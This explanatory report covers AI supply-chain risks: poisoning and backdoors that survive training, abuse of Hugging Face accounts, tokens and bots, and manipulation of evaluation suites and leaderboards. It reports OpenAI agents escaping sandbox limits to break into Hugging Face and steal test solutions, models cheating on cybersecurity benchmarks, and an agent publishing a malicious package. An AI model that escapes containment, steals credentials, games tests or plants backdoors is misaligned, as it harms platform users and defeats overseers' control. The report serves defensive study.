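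Later training also removes some poison, but results conflict on how much. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Graf and colleagues gave their models a bias towards one of two competing brands, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, the poison raised preference for the chosen brand by 19 percentage points, and ordinary instruction training then cut that increase to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards the better one, disabled it.

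Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their strongest backdoor persisted through clean training. It worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last, and larger models retained it better than smaller ones.

The difference may lie in what the clean training covered. Preference training on harmful requests directly targets the behaviour that the refusal backdoor changed, and ordinary conversation includes many opinions and comparisons. Hu and colleagues' clean command-line examples taught the agent to use a computer, but presumably did little to remove a rule about a trigger that never appeared in them. If that is right, a developer can't rely on later training to remove an unknown backdoor unless the clean examples happen to cover the requests that set it off.

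## How have names, accounts and permissions on model hubs been abused?

Poison that could survive a developer's filters and later training still has to reach the developer. Many developers download datasets and models from Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account. The site's software enforces the permissions that account owners set, but it cannot establish whether the person behind a familiar name is trustworthy. Since 2023, security researchers and criminals have exploited users' trust in familiar names, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the site.

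### Who can change what

Each model or dataset on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. The repository's address combines the name of the account that owns it with the name of the model or dataset, and no two accounts can have the same name. The owner can be one person or an organisation, which is an account shared by its members. Developers often write the address into their code, and their programs then fetch whatever files are there.

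A program needs a token to act for an account. A read token lets it download files that the account can see, including private ones, while a write token lets it commit changes to repositories that the account can edit. Anyone without commit access can open a pull request, a proposed change that the owner may accept or refuse.

Users also judge a repository by its downloads, its likes, its place on the trending list, and Hugging Face's badge for verified organisations. None of these affects who can edit the files. According to Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, people easily overlook a missing badge, and a program that downloads a model cannot check whether the model's owner is verified.

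### Malicious code and altered weights

Some model files carry code that attacks the computer that opens them. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that files in Pickle, the most widely used format for saving models at the time, can contain instructions that run when someone loads them. The instructions might steal passwords while the model works normally. Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, which stores only the model's numbers.

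An attacker can also alter those numbers, called the weights, so that the model gives wrong answers or contains a backdoor. Safetensors does not prevent this, and a scanner for malicious code will not detect it, because an altered weight is still an ordinary number. An owner who receives a pull request with new weights cannot check them by reading them, and has to use another program to compare the two versions.

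Most of the known cases on hubs involve malicious code. They still matter for poisoning because an attacker who can publish a harmful program under a trusted name could usually publish altered weights or training data under it too. But these cases provide little evidence about whether anyone would notice the alteration.

### Imitating a trusted name

The best-known case of altered weights was a demonstration. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it answered Yuri Gagarin when asked who first landed on the moon. In 2023 they uploaded the edited model to an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h".

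They argued that standard tests would miss the change, because the edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen is about toxic language, so a mistake about the moon landing would hardly have affected the score anyway. The result still illustrates why a single altered fact is hard to find, since a tester has to ask about the right subject.

The demonstration is weaker evidence of whether people would fall for the name. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported just over 40 downloads. The page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, though it did not mention the false answer. Huynh thought that most people who downloaded the model already knew about the experiment. His company, Mithril Security, was preparing a tool for proving where models come from. A Hugging Face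 spokesperson described the company's framing as an advertisement but agreed that provenance was a key issue.

The security researcher Adrian Wood had more success with a false company account. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case record from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how Wood registered an organisation in a company's name without verification. Employees found it, assumed it was official, joined and uploaded private models. As the organisation's owner, Wood could read and change everything they uploaded, and added a hidden remote-control program to one model. Anyone who then loaded that model would have run the program.

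In *You sound … confused anyways*, Wood explained that machine-learning engineers make attractive targets because their work often requires access to a company's most restricted data. In a later article, *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), he called the way organisations work on Hugging Face the "number one thing" that made such attacks feasible.

Of the hub cases, Wood's experiment comes closest to social engineering of contributors, but it reverses the roles in the XZ attack. Jia Tan was an outsider who had to persuade a maintainer to grant access to an existing project, whereas Wood owned the false organisation from the start and people doing genuine work joined it.

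Protect AI found other accounts that used the names of companies including Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and 23andMe. Several contained malicious code. One model, supposedly from a multinational retailer, would have sent a user's environment variables to an outside server, and Hugging Face's scan had not flagged it. Protect AI does not identify who created these accounts, so some may have been other researchers' experiments.

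### The fake OpenAI release of May 2026

A later imitation used the hub's popularity signals as well as a trusted name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The copy reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a particular file. On Windows, that file installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

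The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that both numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so the number of victims is unknown.

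Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious code on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. Most of the repositories were named like versions of well-known models. HiddenLayer found no altered weights in this campaign. The attacker used the supposed model to get people to run a program.

The accounts that liked the fake release were probably sockpuppets. They only had to press a button, whereas Kumar and Ens had to write complaints that sounded like those of real users. The likes could help move a repository up a list that thousands of people might see, but they could not give the attacker commit access to OpenAI's real repository.

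### Inheriting an abandoned name

An attacker can take over a name that its owner has given up instead of imitating one still in use. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, its name became available to anyone else. The new owner could then recreate a model's old address and upload different files there.

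The danger is greater if the owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. But if a stranger registers the old account name and publishes a model under the old address, the redirect stops and those programs receive the stranger's files. If the owner had deleted the model instead of moving it, users would see an error until someone recreated it.

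Saraf and Balassiano tested the reuse of deleted Hugging Face account names on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. They registered the names of deleted accounts whose models the services still offered, and uploaded their own models with code that connected back to their computers. Deploying these models through the services gave them access to the machines that ran them. Google's catalogue had marked such models as verified, but Google had checked only that customers could deploy them, and the check did not cover later changes in who owned the account name.

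They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose account names anyone could claim. These names are much like the expired web domains that Carlini and colleagues studied. Funnull bought polyfill.io, but an attacker can claim one of these names without a seller's agreement or a public sale that might warn users.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning downloads to a specific revision. If a new owner has replaced the whole repository, that revision is no longer there and the download should fail. A program that specifies only the repository's name will download whatever the new owner has uploaded.

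### Trusting an official helper

Hugging Face offered a service that converted models from Pickle to Safetensors. Anyone could submit any public model in a suitable format for conversion, without the owner's permission. An automated account, SFconvertbot, then sent the owner a pull request with the converted file. The account had made 42,657 contributions by early 2024, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them.

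That year, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take control of the service by submitting a malicious model for conversion. The attacker could then steal the bot's token and send pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the site, or change models as the service converted them. HiddenLayer confirmed that the method worked but did not steal the token.

Although the bot was only a contributor, owners approved its changes very readily. The owners of one Google image model, downloaded more than 3.8 million times in a month, had accepted a single pull request, which came from the bot. They had rejected another that only changed the text of the model's introduction. Owners could not check the bot's new file by reading it, as they could the rejected text.

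HiddenLayer raised the possibility that someone had already abused the service, but found no case of it. The size of the bot's record shows how many owners could have been exposed, but not how many received a malicious file. Conversion should change only the format, so owners worried about a conversion they had accepted could repeat it on an isolated computer and have a program compare the weights.

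The bot had a long record of useful work, an official name and a plausible security reason for every change. A patient infiltrator would want a similar reputation. An attacker who hijacked the bot would have gained its reputation without doing the work, much as the people who stole Junon's npm login gained his.

### Finding a maintainer's token

Some maintainers accidentally published their access tokens, which attackers could have used without persuading anyone. For *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) searched public pages on GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023 and found 1,681 tokens that still worked. Of these, 655 gave write permission, including 77 that gave it to organisations.

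The affected organisations included Meta (which published Llama 2), EleutherAI (Pythia) and BigScience (BLOOM). To prove the access was real, Lanyado's team created a model repository called "test" in Meta's organisation. A thief could have replaced files in models that had millions of downloads.

Fourteen datasets were also open to changes, and some had hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. This is the most direct evidence that an outsider could have gained a dataset maintainer's permissions on a hub. Lanyado does not report changing any of these datasets or finding that someone else had, and did not test whether maintainers would notice a poisoned edit. Such an edit would presumably appear in the repository's history under the name of the person who leaked the token, so a colleague might take it for routine work.

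A project with many maintainers may review changes more thoroughly, but each maintainer is another person who might leak a token. BigScience's openness was in many ways a strength, but one careless member with write permission could have exposed its models.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to restrict their internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began escaping those restrictions on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the tests, including solutions.

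On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents. The agents could have altered files in those users' repositories with the credentials alone. People were still exposing working credentials more than two and a half years after Lanyado's search.

The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's servers ran hidden commands when they processed it. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one part of the system to having administrative access across several groups of servers. By comparison, Jia Tan needed about 14 months to get commit access to one compression library.

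On 12 July an agent downloaded a private file from a user's account using a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material, the secret data its systems use to mark tokens as genuine. The agent did not need the user's password or consent. OpenAI describes only a download, but an intruder with enough control of a hub could presumably replace files as well. A dataset's maintainers could vet their colleagues, review every submission and protect their tokens, and still have no defence against someone who controls the platform.

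Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company announced the intrusion three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved and disclosed it the next day.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The true total may be higher, because the reconstruction includes only the actions investigators recovered. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the tests.

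Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). It was more definite about the company's own software packages, which it described as "verified clean". By the time of the reconstruction, Hugging Face had concluded that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models or datasets beyond the five it identified.

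The agents created datasets on the public part of the site to pass commands to the machines they controlled and to store copies of stolen files. They also modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a pull request, which closed without becoming part of any release. Neither company reports that the agents altered data that other people train on.

The agents' goal probably explains much of that outcome. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the tests by stealing the answers, and poisoned training data would not have helped. Another intruder with the same access might have looked for popular datasets to change.

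The agents did try tampering inside OpenAI's systems, where it could help them. They stored their own file under the name of a trusted component of a security test, so a later request for that component could have returned theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task used the file.

### What has been fixed

The responses to these cases often dealt with a particular account or token and left the underlying problem in place.

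| Case | Response | Later evidence or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Hugging Face disabled the repository | Imitation of trusted names continued in 2026 |
| Wood's false company organisation | The case record gives no specific fix | In March 2024 Wood still considered organisations the main weakness |
| Exposed tokens, 2023 | Many owners revoked their tokens on the day of the report, and Hugging Face disabled an old type of organisation token | Agents found 14 working credentials in July 2026 |
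| Conversion bot, 2024 | HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing but did not report a fix | Owners had already accepted many of the bot's changes |
| Reused account names, 2025 | Google began daily checks and stopped customers from deploying affected models | Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk "still exists" |
| Fake OpenAI release, May 2026 | Hugging Face removed the repository | Removal could not recover stolen passwords |
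| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face closed the entry route, rebuilt affected servers and replaced credentials | Hugging Face advised users to replace their own tokens as a precaution |

The two cases of exposed credentials are the clearest example. Revoking a token stops anyone from using it again, but doesn't prevent somebody from publishing another by mistake. Lanyado had recommended that Hugging Face constantly search for exposed tokens and either revoke them or warn their owners.

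### Was any case an infiltration?

In these cases, attackers and researchers copied names, claimed abandoned ones, found tokens or took control of a service. None was an infiltration like the XZ attack, in which Lasse Collin knowingly gave Jia Tan authority over an existing project after months of useful contributions. Wood deceived real people into joining an organisation, but nobody promoted him in return for his work.

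No infiltration is known, but as with software, this is weak evidence that none has happened. Researchers announced most of these cases themselves, and the fake OpenAI release contained malicious code that a security company could recognise. An infiltrator who poisoned a dataset would not announce it, and the dataset would contain no such code.

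## What could a trusted contributor do to an evaluation suite?

An attacker who alters an evaluation suite can change models' scores without changing the models. Developers use those scores to choose training data, as the Olmo 3 team did, and to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that test results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that might cause severe harm. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) says that companies also use coding test scores to decide which tools to buy.

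### The parts of a suite

A score depends on five parts of a suite, and a change to any of them can move it.

| Part | What it does | What a dishonest change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Set the tasks | Favour a model that has already seen them |
| Reference answers | Define what counts as correct | Turn right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse |
| Prompt format | Sets the wording and layout of each question | Confuse some models more than others |
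| Scoring code | Compares the model's answer with the reference answer | Reject valid answers or accept bad ones |
| Default settings | Limit such things as answer length and number of attempts | Stop a model before it finishes |

Different people may control a test's settings and its data. The LM Evaluation Harness guide *Your First Task* explains how to add a test to this widely used suite from EleutherAI. The contributor writes a short settings file that points to a dataset on Hugging Face. Whoever maintains that dataset could change the questions or answers without touching the harness, unless the test is pinned to a specific version of the dataset.

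### Who maintains the main suites

Dozens of organisations, including Nvidia, Cohere and BigScience, use EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. EleutherAI released version 0.4.12 of the harness in May 2026 (*lm-eval 0.4.12*). Under the project's contribution rules, newcomers must sign a licence agreement for their work, and anyone who proposes a new test should run it on a publicly available model and compare the result with published scores.

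That comparison would expose a badly broken test but would probably miss a flaw that doesn't affect the model the contributor chose. Review by another person is the main protection against such flaws. An automated security check from August 2025, which Ecosyste.ms republished, found recorded approvals for 22 of 30 sampled changes. Maintainers may well have read the other eight without recording it.

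Inspect Evals is a collection of tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples and has grown to more than 120 evaluations. Volunteers used to add new evaluations by submitting their code to the collection. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the maintainers could no longer keep up quality and compatibility in a single package, so they stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. Authors now keep an evaluation in their own repository and ask Inspect Evals to list a pinned revision of it.

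Before listing an evaluation, Inspect Evals runs automated checks, such as confirming that the pinned revision exists. Anthropic's model Claude then checks whether the code matches its description and looks for signs of malicious behaviour, such as stealing passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude if it blocks a submission. Evaluations no longer have to meet the project's standards for validity and scoring to be listed, and the maintainers describe their quality checks on outside evaluations as "fairly minimal".

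The rules are stricter for the older evaluations still in the package. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to add tests for important code, try the evaluation on a few questions and change its version number if an edit could affect results. An AI system reviews each proposal before a person does. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, adds that the maintainers now accept proposals only from contributors they have already approved. Anyone else can report a problem and upload test-run records that demonstrate it. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains the project.

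An approved contributor still can't accept changes, so an infiltrator would need either another promotion or a maintainer who trusted familiar names too readily. An earlier project page, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, listed quick responses to contributors among the maintainers' three main objectives. That goal helps honest contributors, but sockpuppets like Kumar and Ens could cite it to pressure a maintainer who fell behind.

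BIG-bench is an older collection of tests in a Google-owned repository. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* describes how researchers at 132 institutions created it, choosing more than 200 tasks by ten criteria. The repository has a contribution guide, but as of March 2025 its last change dated from July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. In a quiet project, the written rules matter less than who still has commit access. Few people would want a sudden update, as with a finished dataset.

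Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents that work through a computer's command line, has a more demanding review process for its new science tasks. Its team posts every proposal publicly, and each one gets an automatic review and an assessment by a subject expert. Engineers then review the finished code, and the team runs leading AI agents on the accepted tasks to check their difficulty. An infiltrator would have to satisfy several people with different skills.

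### What an attacker could want

A company might want to raise its own model's score or lower a competitor's. An attacker could do this without naming either model in the code. Some models tend to write "10 km" where others write "10", so a scoring rule that accepts only one form favours the models that use it.

It would be more dangerous to make a model look less capable than it is. Some tests measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or other serious harm, and developers may add safeguards when the score is high enough. If a suite marked correct answers as wrong, a developer might release the model without those safeguards.

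An attacker could also leak a test's answers into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every model tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the question for some of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. No insider had to leak anything, because the problems came from real software projects whose public code many developers train on. If a suite's answers are secret, a contributor with access to them could add them to a public dataset, and models trained on that dataset would then score too high.

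A suite is also a program that testers run on their own computers, which often hold access keys for the models under test. Malicious code in an update could steal those keys, as the March 2026 version of LiteLLM did with passwords and cloud keys. Security companies already look for this kind of theft, so they would be more likely to notice it than a changed reference answer.

### How a few answers can move a score

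Suppose a developer tests a model's ability to do something dangerous with 200 questions, and requires extra safeguards at a score of 60% or more. The model gets 124 questions right:

124 / 200 = 62%

Now a contributor proposes stricter answer matching, perhaps explaining, reasonably, that the old rule accepted too many sloppy answers. The new rule doesn't accept "ten" as a match for "10". If the model wrote six of its correct answers in words, its score falls to 118/200, or 59%, and the developer doesn't add the safeguards.

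Wrong reference answers could have the same effect. Altering five that the model would otherwise match lowers the score to 119/200, or 59.5%. An attacker who didn't know which questions the model would get right could alter ten reference answers at random. The model would lose about six correct answers on average (10 × 0.62 = 6.2), and its score would fall below 60% more than eight times in ten.

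A drop of three percentage points would not look strange. With 200 questions, the standard error (the typical variation in a score from the chance choice of questions) is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

A careful developer would therefore leave a margin and add the safeguards at, say, 50%. The attacker would then have to remove 25 correct answers instead of five, which somebody would be more likely to notice. The developer could also save the model's answers, score them with both versions of the suite and compare the results question by question to see which scores had changed, however small the overall drop.

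Honest mistakes in real suites have moved scores by similar or much larger amounts. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that faults in answer matching made agents look 5.2% better on WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites. They also cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some airline tasks were impossible by design, and the scoring code accepted an empty reply to them. An agent that never replied scored 38%, more than one that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

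### How long honest errors last

SWE-bench Verified shows how long errors can survive even in a famous test. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after three experts had independently reviewed each candidate problem. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least 59.4% of those had flawed tests or descriptions. In one case, a solution could pass only if it used a function name that the description never mentioned.

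The audit concentrated on suspicious problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole suite. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The first faults were also found in less than eighteen months, long before OpenAI stopped using the test. By July 2025, Zhu and colleagues could already cite studies showing that some wrong solutions passed and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect.

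OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation after a later audit led it to estimate that about 30% of that suite's tasks were broken as well. An automated process with human supervision identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a team of software engineers identified 249. In a suite with that many broken tasks, an attacker's bad test could easily be mistaken for an honest error.

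Expert review has missed simpler errors too. Nine subject experts helped check the 102 data-analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench over several rounds. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later had language models compare the tasks' instructions, reference solutions and scoring code, and found 12 defects. The suite's creators confirmed all 12. One task asked for molecules in a standard chemical notation, but the scoring code checked for drug names, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

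Other audits suggest that such faults are common. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) summarises earlier work that found wrong answers in the general-knowledge test MMLU and showed that correcting a database test could change which method ranked highest. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 runs that five suites had marked as failures. Scoring errors were common enough to matter, though the samples were too small to estimate rates reliably, and the audit did not look for undeserved passes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

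These honest errors show that a bad answer can survive expert review for many months, but they are not enough to estimate how long a malicious change would typically last. Most of the errors were present from the start, so nobody could compare the results with those of a sound earlier version. If a contributor changed an established suite, that comparison would be possible. But an attacker could choose a change that affected few models and had a believable reason behind it.

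Automated audits may shorten that time. Tu and colleagues checked 50 biology tasks with five language models for less than $15. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 problems that human experts had separately identified. Experts still have to judge each warning, and the study did not test deliberately hidden errors. At that price, though, maintainers could afford to repeat the audit after every important change.

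### How people have influenced leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's position. The researchers had warned the Arena team in September 2024 and cast no dishonest votes on the real site.

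Huang et al. (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's developers on defences, including a login and tests to block bots. They concluded that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. The defences work against strangers with many accounts, but not against someone who helps run the leaderboard and can decide which models or votes count.

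The operators' ordinary decisions can greatly affect scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, even without any false votes.

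*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which could help them tune their models to Arena users' tastes. Some of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more models.

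The dispute concerned a policy, and Singh and colleagues suggested that the problems might have developed gradually from many separate decisions. Nobody showed that an operator had joined the project to corrupt it. But an infiltrator in that position could use private testing to favour a company without altering any votes. Under the policy Arena updated in April 2026, developers who want an early score for an unreleased model must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score.

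### Would rival laboratories notice?

Laboratories compete over test scores, so a rival has good reason to investigate a surprising result. The case of Llama 4 supports this argument. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that an experimental version of the model reached second place on the Arena. When Meta released the official version, users quickly noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the version they had voted for. The Arena team published more than 2,000 comparisons and tightened its rules.

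Anyone who reruns an altered evaluation suite will get the same wrong results, because the scoring code is the same. To detect the problem, they would have to read individual results or use an independently written version of the test.

Cybersecurity tests show that pass rates can be misleading unless someone audits the results for cheating. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the records it examined from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a closer audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. NIST's figure is a share of records rather than passes, but the gap is still very large. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Anthropic had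 reported near-100% pass rates on Cybench for one of its models without an audit for cheating.

Shared suites also reduce the number of independent checks. When the UK AI Security Institute introduced Inspect Evals, it explained that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which wasted effort and left the code without peer review. Sharing one version lets more people inspect it, but leaves fewer independent versions to compare its results against if something goes wrong.

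Rivals have the least reason to investigate when a suite understates a dangerous ability. A competitor may gain from exposing an inflated coding score, but has little to gain from proving that another company's model is better at hacking than its score suggests. OpenAI began its SWE-bench Verified audit with problems that a strong model kept failing. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer might welcome such failures as evidence of safety. Government testers and independent safety researchers have more reason to investigate, provided they don't rely on the same faulty suite.

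Competition therefore protects best against large, visible exaggerations of a model's abilities. Ganhotra proposes that leaderboards publish an audit trail with the results of checks for faulty questions and leaked answers, along with a second score on any cleaned-up set of questions. This would help rivals check the test as well as the score.

No infiltration of an evaluation suite is publicly known. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face sought test solutions, but not by winning a maintainer's trust. The audits of 2025 and 2026 looked for faulty tasks and ways to cheat but did not investigate the people who had contributed the tasks, so they might not have distinguished a planted error from an honest one.

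## Would an attacker spend years on this when cheaper routes exist?

Most attackers probably would not spend years on this. Jia Tan took about 14 months to get commit access to XZ Utils and another 14 to publish the backdoor. Anyone who wants to interfere with an AI system has faster options, so infiltration makes sense only for an attacker who needs something they can't provide.

### The case against patience

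An outsider can put text on web pages and wait for a crawler to copy it, or buy expired domains, which in 2023 would have given control of 0.01% of a large image dataset for $60 a year. An outsider can also publish a lookalike of a popular dataset, or search public pages for a token that a maintainer has posted by mistake. None of these routes requires earning a project's trust by fixing bugs first. Software attackers seem to prefer such routes, since known cases of stolen access far outnumber known infiltrations.

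Two incidents involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 support the sceptics. In a 34.5-hour run during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the maintainer refused it. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* contrasts this with a separate test by Anthropic, in which the model published a malicious package directly on PyPI without needing anyone's approval. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it, and it stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner. Two incidents can't establish how often either route succeeds.

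An attacker who wants to misuse an AI agent may not need to poison its training. They could instead use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads while it works, such as a bug report. This can take effect the same day. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of getting an injection to work against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

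Poisoned training data has to get through several uncertain stages before it is of any use. Suppose an infiltrator has a 30% chance of becoming a maintainer, and the developer they care about has a 20% chance of using the next release. Suppose also that the poison has a 50% chance of surviving filters and later training, and that the attacker has a 50% chance of then being able to exploit the finished model:

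0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5%

These numbers are invented, and higher ones are defensible, but multiplying the probabilities of four uncertain steps will usually give a small number. The XZ attacker faced fewer unknowns because Linux distributions already included the library, and anyone could install Debian and test the backdoor on it. It is much harder to test an attack on a developer's private training process, and the attacker might wait a year to learn whether it had worked.

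### What the extra time buys

Unlike malicious software, poisoned data has no effect until a developer collects it and trains on it, which may happen only once per model. Suppose a developer downloads a dataset once, at a random moment in the year. If the poisoned version is online for three hours, about as long as the malicious axios releases were, the chance that the developer gets it is 3 in 8,760, or 0.03%. If it is online for five weeks, as with XZ Utils, the chance is about 10%. A maintainer whose poisoned version stayed online all year would be certain to reach that developer.

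An attacker who doesn't mind which developers use the data has less need for persistence, because a dataset with 300,000 downloads a month gets more than 1,000 every three hours on average.

The three-hour figure may not apply to datasets. People caught the axios attack quickly because security companies watch software packages, but nobody is known to watch edits to datasets as closely. A quiet edit with a stolen token might therefore last for months too, which would remove much of the infiltrator's advantage. Lanyado's search for exposed tokens did not test this.

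An infiltrator who becomes a maintainer would have more control over labels, filters and published hashes than a thief with a stolen access token. If the first attempt fails, the infiltrator can try again in the next release, whereas the thief loses access when the owner cancels the token.

Maintainers also answer complaints, as Jia Tan did when the backdoor caused Valgrind errors, whereas the axios attackers could only delete warnings. The maintainer of a poisoned dataset could thank the person who reported a strange row, remove that row and call it a formatting mistake. Most people would accept that explanation because it is usually true of strange rows.

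In the table below, M marks a figure measured in an experiment or a real case, or calculated from such a measurement, and J marks a judgement. Judgements outnumber measurements, particularly for persistence and detection.

| Route | Cost | Time | Reach | Persistence | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on web pages | Low per page (J), but about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents (M) | Until the next crawl (J) | Any dataset built from that crawl (J) | Long, once the crawl has copied it (J) | Low (J) |
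| Expired domains | $60 a year for 0.01% of one dataset (M) | Days (J) | Over 800 downloads in six months (M) | While the attacker keeps the domain (J) | High if users check hashes, otherwise low (J) |
| Lookalike | Low (J) | Under 18 hours to top a trending list (M) | Hard to know, since attackers can inflate download counts (J) | Until the hub removes it (J) | High for malicious code, lower for data (J) |
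| Stolen token | Low to moderate (J) | About two weeks for axios (M) | Everyone who downloads the new version (J) | Hours for axios (M), perhaps months for a dataset (J) | High for software, lower for data (J) |
| Infiltration | High (J) | About 28 months for XZ Utils, one to two for event-stream (M) | Everyone who downloads the new version or later ones (J) | Five weeks for XZ Utils (M), perhaps years for a dataset (J) | Low if the attacker is careful (J) |

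### Who would choose which route

Nobody has caught a dataset infiltrator, so any match between attackers and routes is a guess based mainly on the software cases.

Thieves want money soon, as the axios attackers apparently did, so they have little use for a backdoor in a model that may come out next year. Stolen tokens and lookalikes suit them better. People who object to AI training want to spoil data in general rather than reach one developer, so they put bad text on their own websites, which costs almost nothing and is often legal.

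Changing a model's opinions is harder than planting a hidden trigger. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, poison meant to change opinions had to make up a large share of the training data. An outsider would need an enormous number of pages to reach that share, so a maintainer's authority over a whole dataset would be more useful to an attacker with this goal.

A company that wants better test scores might be able to infiltrate an evaluation suite at little extra expense, because it already employs engineers who could do useful work on the suite under their own names. Other companies' engineers do this for honest reasons. The main risk would be a scandal if anyone found out.

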